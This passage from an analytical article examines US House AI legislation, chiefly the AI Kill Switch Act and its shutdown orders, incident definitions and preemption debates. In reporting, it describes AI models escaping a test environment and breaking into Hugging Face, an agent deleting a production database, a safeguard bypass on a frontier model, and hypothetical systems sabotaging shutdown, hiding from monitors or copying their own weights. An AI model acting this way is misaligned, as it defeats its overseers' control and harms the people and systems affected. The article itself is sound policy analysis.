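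Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, objected that the approach was "ex-post", meaning regulators would act only after harm had occurred. She wanted transparency requirements and safety built into products from the start, and compared waiting to regulate AI to the failure to regulate social media 20 years earlier. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute said the report described many harms but offered few meaningful ways to address them, and was "heavily tipped in favor of AI adoption". Willmary Escoto of Access Now, a digital rights group, was more positive, but wanted companies to assess an algorithm's likely effects before deploying it.

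Fazlullah's objection is a fair criticism of much of the report, but not of sectoral regulation itself, because some sectoral regulators act before any harm occurs. The FDA, for example, can keep a dangerous pacemaker off the market. The approach is weaker where no regulator reviews products in advance, as with most chatbots, because the incremental principle makes Congress likely to wait for evidence of harm. Her criticism is closer to Lieu's position than the report is. He used the FDA as his model in 2023, and by 2025 he was arguing for regulation before a disaster.

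Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for strict safety rules, commended the report for supporting AI standards, evaluations and research, and for accepting that AI can create some truly new risks. The Senate's AI working group had published its own policy roadmap in May 2024, which critics had faulted for lacking specific proposals. Kudrin and colleagues considered the House report a more developed starting point for legislation than the Senate roadmap, though they doubted it would shape what Congress did under the incoming Trump administration.

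### After the report

The task force's work ended when it delivered the report. In February 2025 Obernolte was pushing for a select committee on AI to succeed the task force. He said in Axios' *What we're hearing Obernolte on AI, approps and more* (2025) that the standing committees feared losing jurisdiction, but insisted he was not trying to take it from them. Lieu also called for a select committee that June.

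Another, narrower priority for Lieu was funding the AI Safety Institute, the government's center for testing AI. He told Axios in February 2025 that if Congress funded it, the executive branch would have to carry out the work. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Lieu later complained at a summit that he could not name "a single law passed this term by House Republican leadership" with any guardrails on AI, according to a page from his office. The Take It Down Act of 2025 is arguably an exception, since it criminalized publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. But it deals with one harmful use of AI and does not regulate how companies develop or test their models.

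### The American Leadership in AI Act

On April 27, 2026, Lieu and Obernolte introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), H.R. 8516, to turn part of the report into law. The bill combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals, many of which other members had already introduced. GovInfo lists Lieu as the lead sponsor.

| Subject | Task force's recommendation | Provision in the bill |
|---|---|---|
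| Testing and standards | Support AI evaluation and technical standards | A federal center for voluntary standards and testing |
| Research | Put the National AI Research Resource into law | Included, along with research prizes |
| Government use | Disclose how agencies use AI; hire more experts | AI officers in agencies and a council to coordinate them |
| Deepfakes | Combat the growing harm | Lawsuits over intimate images; higher penalties for AI fraud |
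| Education and small business | Support AI skills and literacy | Scholarships, school programs and resources for small firms |
| State laws | Study the rules that apply to AI | None |
| Privacy | Pass general, technology-neutral privacy law | None |
| Autonomous weapons | Oversee Pentagon policy | None |

Some of the bill's omissions matter more than others. Congress can oversee the Pentagon without a new law, so the bill did not need to cover that recommendation, but enacting privacy protections does require one. The bill also has no section on copyright or on restricting open models, on which the task force had avoided taking a firm position.

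The bill mostly supports research, training and government work. For instance, it includes the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to shared computing and data. In Augusta Free Press' *House task force on AI releases first report of recommendations*, Beyer had pointed to the task force's recommendation to put the resource into law, and he co-led a separate bill to do so.

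The provision closest to Lieu's earlier idea of an agency would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a legal basis for six years. The center could measure what AI systems can do, develop voluntary standards and support "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. It would also have to assess how AI could threaten national or economic security. The bill authorizes $10 million for the center in fiscal 2027, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

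The center would have no new enforcement power, and the provision would not require any company to share data with it. If a company did share information, no federal, state, local or tribal agency could use it to regulate that company. This rule should encourage companies to cooperate, but it makes the center much less useful to regulators. If a company shared test results that revealed a dangerous flaw in its model, the center could use them to develop better tests for everyone, but the company's regulator would have to find the flaw some other way.

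The bill is therefore far from an FDA for AI. It also omits a duty to disclose safety tests, which Lieu had called for in June 2025. MacKenzie, in *Representatives Lieu, Obernolte Introduce AI Bill*, stresses that the standards and testing are voluntary and says the bill incorporates "some" of the task force's recommendations. He writes for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose president called the bill a thoughtful proposal for accelerating American innovation. Nextgov's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package* (2026) describes the bill as "sweeping", which is true of its range of subjects, though it requires little of the companies that build AI.

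The main exception is protection for whistleblowers, which would stop employers from retaliating against people who expose AI risks or misconduct. This could matter a good deal where testing is voluntary, because employees may be the only people outside management who know that a test went badly.

The package also gave Lieu a way to advance some of his smaller bills. It includes prize competitions like those in his AI Grand Challenges Act, and its section on federal AI standards has the same aim as his earlier bill requiring agencies and their vendors to follow NIST's risk guidelines.

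Because the bill combined so many proposals, the House referred it to the Science Committee and six others, each responsible for the parts within its jurisdiction. In September 2026 it was still pending in the Science Committee, and LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) listed only three sponsors besides Lieu and Obernolte, all three Democrats. The bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it in the lame-duck session.

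Some of its contents also appear in the Great American AI Act, a draft of which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, Obernolte's office describes the draft as building on the task force. The draft incorporates Lieu's AI Grand Challenges Act, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would also preempt some state AI laws. The task force had left the question of preemption to a study, and Obernolte and Lieu have since disagreed on it.

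## The AI Kill Switch Act and the dispute over state laws

In the summer of 2026, Lieu and Obernolte introduced separate bills on frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems. Lieu's bill would let the federal government order a company to shut a system down. Obernolte's bill, written with Lori Trahan, would set national rules on transparency and audits, and would stop states from adding some of their own.

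Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on July 23. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to slow or stop their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could order them to slow or stop those systems.

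### Which systems and companies

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The bill applies to a company that operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or a programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have had at least $500 million in revenue from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and noncommercial uses are exempt. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, said in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that few companies would reach the revenue threshold, although state AI safety laws had mostly covered only frontier models, not products built on them.

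The words "such technology" could be read in two ways. They could mean all of a company's expensive systems together, in which case the largest developers clearly qualify. They could also mean each system separately. A model released in June 2026 would then have earned nothing in 2025, so the bill would not cover it until January 2027 at the earliest. That delay would defeat much of the bill's purpose, because people understand the behavior of new models least.

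The $100 million test also covers fewer models than it appears to. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) states that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, one chip completes about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. The table shows the cost at three assumed rental prices.

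| Assumed price per chip-hour | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Operations that cost $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $104 million | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| $3.00 | $208 million | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |

At $2 an hour, a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations would pass the test, but one trained with half as many would cost about $69 million and fail. Newer chips that do more work per dollar would lower these figures. Counting experiments and abandoned runs as well as the final training run would raise them, which could make a borderline model pass. The bill's wording seems to allow this, because it refers to the computing power used to develop a system. Some of Anthropic's 2026 models could therefore pass or fail depending on how CISA does the accounting.

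CISA could correct this, because the Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, taking into account what systems can do and how companies deploy them and release their weights. The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger and that CISA would have too much discretion. The first objection is sound, but it weakens the second, because if Congress cannot write a good test for dangerous AI into the law, somebody has to be able to change the test.

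### Incidents, orders and fines

Within 90 days, the Secretary would also have to issue rules requiring companies to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary would have to consider requiring milder options too, such as slowing a system, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its work to an earlier version.

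A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would allow seven. The Kill Switch Act defines four kinds of incident, all of which must happen outside structured testing:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
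- A system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the item on deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. Lieu has written about an AI agent that deleted a software company's production database in April 2026. The damage was presumably far below $100 million, but CISA could still call the deletion a loss of control if the agent was pursuing a goal nobody intended. Today's agents misbehave often enough that companies might have to file many reports, mostly about minor failures.

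Another limit on the power to issue orders is that the Secretary would first have to determine that an incident "has occurred". The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before making that determination, but neither could veto the order. Lieu describes the bill as covering a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", but the text mentions credible risks only in the part about what companies should be able to do. If CISA learned that a model could help to cause a disaster but had not yet been involved in one, the bill would not let the Secretary shut it down.

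Lieu also says the government would restrict a system first and shut it down only as a last resort. The bill requires only that an order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so the Secretary could start with a shutdown in a serious case. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify this. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for these reports.

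A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The larger fine is modest for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), or about $185 million a day, so the maximum fine would be about 11 percent of its revenue. If a shutdown cost a company more than $20 million a day in sales, it would lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. But the Attorney General could also sue, and ignoring a judge's order would have much more serious consequences.

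### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu's office said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addressed the problems raised by the Hugging Face breach. This is doubtful. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the incident occurred during an internal evaluation, and reports that one of the models involved was unreleased.

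The exemption for testing is sensible because testers deliberately provoke bad behavior, and a company that had to report every instance might test less. But the exemption seems to cover the breach, as the CyberScoop piece points out. CISA could reasonably counter that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that a system that has reached another company's servers has left that environment. OpenAI could reply that the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined. Lieu could settle this by exempting only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

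Whether the bill covers the unreleased model depends on what "such technology" means, the problem raised earlier. If the bill applies to each model separately, it does not cover a model that a company has not yet offered to anyone. If it applies to a company's systems as a group, OpenAI's commercial products would bring the company under the law, and the unreleased model could be covered too. The bill should be clear about which reading applies, since a developer's most capable model is often one it has not released.

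### The June export-control order

Lieu's best argument for the bill comes from an earlier episode. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, it turned both models off for everyone. On June 26 the government let a limited set of vetted users back into Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. According to *License to Model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, the government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

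The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon operable. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It also said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

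Lieu argued in August that Washington had "improvise[d] with a blunt trade instrument", with no defined thresholds of risk and nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, had also criticized the lack of proportionate remedies. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought export law plausibly authorized the order, but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to such remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe deployments if a statute made the process fair, clear and grounded in technical facts.

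This is a good case for writing a procedure in advance, but a weaker one for Lieu's, because his bill probably would not have applied in June. The government feared what people might do with the models after bypassing the safeguards, and had not claimed that either model had escaped control or caused mass harm. The bill also would not limit the use of export controls, so if officials again worried about a model that had not yet caused an incident, they could send another letter like the one in June.

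### Objections to the bill

The CyberScoop piece compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in that access a year later. The piece argues that a mandatory off switch is a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit, especially once banks, power grids and water systems depend on AI agents.

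The comparison does not fit hosted models very well. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, as Anthropic did within hours in June. The bill also leaves the switch with the company and lets the government only order its use. Still, the worry about infrastructure is reasonable. The Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the bill does not repeat that requirement for emergency orders, where it would matter most.

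Bhargava expected some opposition because these controls are costly to build and existing systems may lack them. These objections are more plausible for fine-grained controls, such as disabling one capability, than for a complete shutdown. They are also more plausible for companies that build products on another developer's model, because those companies may have to rely on that developer for the controls.

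Lieu told CNBC in August that the bill as written would not affect open models. In the interview, which his office reposted as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he called this a difficult problem because the developer cannot fix copies that others have already changed. He left open the possibility of including such models in an alert system later. The gap will matter more as open models improve, and CNBC noted that Chinese ones such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 were quickly catching up with American frontier models.

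The same weakness affects closed models. The bill's examples of losing control include a system that gains unauthorized access to its own weights. If the system copied those weights to a computer elsewhere, the copy would keep running even if the developer shut down all of its own servers. The bill is most useful against a system that misbehaves while still on its developer's servers, and less useful in the more extreme cases that make people want a kill switch.

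A government could also use the power against companies it dislikes. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the June order. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. Only days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models, but with protections against political favoritism.

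The bill offers more protection than an export-control letter. An order would require a defined incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and a company could challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. But a company that first wanted the order reconsidered would have to petition the same Secretary within 48 hours, while continuing to obey it. If the Secretary did not answer in five days, the petition would fail. The order would have no expiration date. Since almost any unintended behavior might count as a loss of control, a hostile administration would probably not have to wait long for an incident. It would help if orders expired automatically and the Secretary could renew them only with new evidence.

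Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill is clear about who would use the switch but much less clear about when its use would be justified.

Foreign governments also have reasons to worry. Politico reported in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told American diplomats to push back on talk of a US "kill switch" after that summer's abrupt restrictions. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argued that the June shutdown had angered Europeans and hurt the cyber defenders who were using the models. A bill with "kill switch" in its title will not help Rubio's effort. But the June order had already shown that Washington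 could cut off foreign users, and a law with stated triggers would at least make that risk easier to judge.

The bill's supporters include Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI and ControlAI, which campaigns on the danger of human extinction from superintelligent AI. Lieu often cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down. His office describes the poll as being about that ability, and voters might feel differently about letting a cabinet secretary order a shutdown.

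### Floor or ceiling

The Kill Switch Act would exempt confidential information from state open-records laws when companies give it to the Secretary, but it does not otherwise address federal preemption of state laws on AI. Lieu and Obernolte disagree about broader preemption, a question their task force left to a study in 2024.

Lieu is open to federal preemption of state AI laws. In December 2025 he said federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026). After President Trump issued an executive order to restrict state regulation of AI, Lieu's office said that only Congress could create a national framework that preempts state laws. But he would reject a bill that made the federal standard a ceiling. If Congress gave companies 15 days to report an incident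 and a state wanted a report within three, companies would have to meet the state's deadline under a federal floor but could ignore it under a ceiling.

Obernolte and Trahan began with a proposal closer to a ceiling on state regulation, a June draft of the Great American AI Act that would have preempted state rules for three years. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, grew out of that draft. Its requirements increase with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, ongoing assessments and model cards (documents describing a model). *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an op-ed that Lieu's office reposted, describes the result as a uniform national standard. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

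California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on AI oversight and transparency. Developers usually offer the same model across the country, so one strict state can in practice set the standard for the rest. This is why the industry wants a federal ceiling on state rules, and why supporters of strict rules want to protect the states' power to act. A ceiling would be easier to defend if Congress updated its AI laws often, but it has shown no sign of doing so.

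On November 19 Trahan moved to Lieu's side of the argument, releasing an outline that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal standard and preempt weaker ones "to create a federal floor". Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed. The outline would give companies little relief, because a company that met the federal standard would usually satisfy a weaker state law anyway. It could also lead to lawsuits over which laws are more protective. For example, a state might require a different kind of audit that is neither clearly stricter nor clearly weaker than the federal one.

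Lieu's own pitch to industry has the same difficulty. On November 9, Broadband Breakfast reported, he asked companies whether they would rather have Washington or 50 states regulate them. Under a federal floor, which states could add to, companies could end up regulated by both. They might still accept a floor if the federal rules were good enough that few states saw a need to add to them. Lieu is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would set a floor of its own. It would also fill a gap in the Kill Switch Act, which does not require anyone to look for dangers before releasing a model.

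### The lame-duck session

Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before adjourning. He told Bloomberg Government in November that the bill was a "common sense idea" that Congress could pass in the lame-duck session. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Like his other pending bills, it will expire in early January if Congress has not passed it.

Lieu's position in the party is stronger than when he proposed a federal AI agency in 2023. He is one of three co-chairs of the House Democratic Commission on AI, which Hakeem Jeffries convened. When he becomes caucus chair in January, Democrats will control the House, and he will be one of the leaders who set its agenda. If the Kill Switch Act has expired by then, he could reintroduce it with its definitions fixed.
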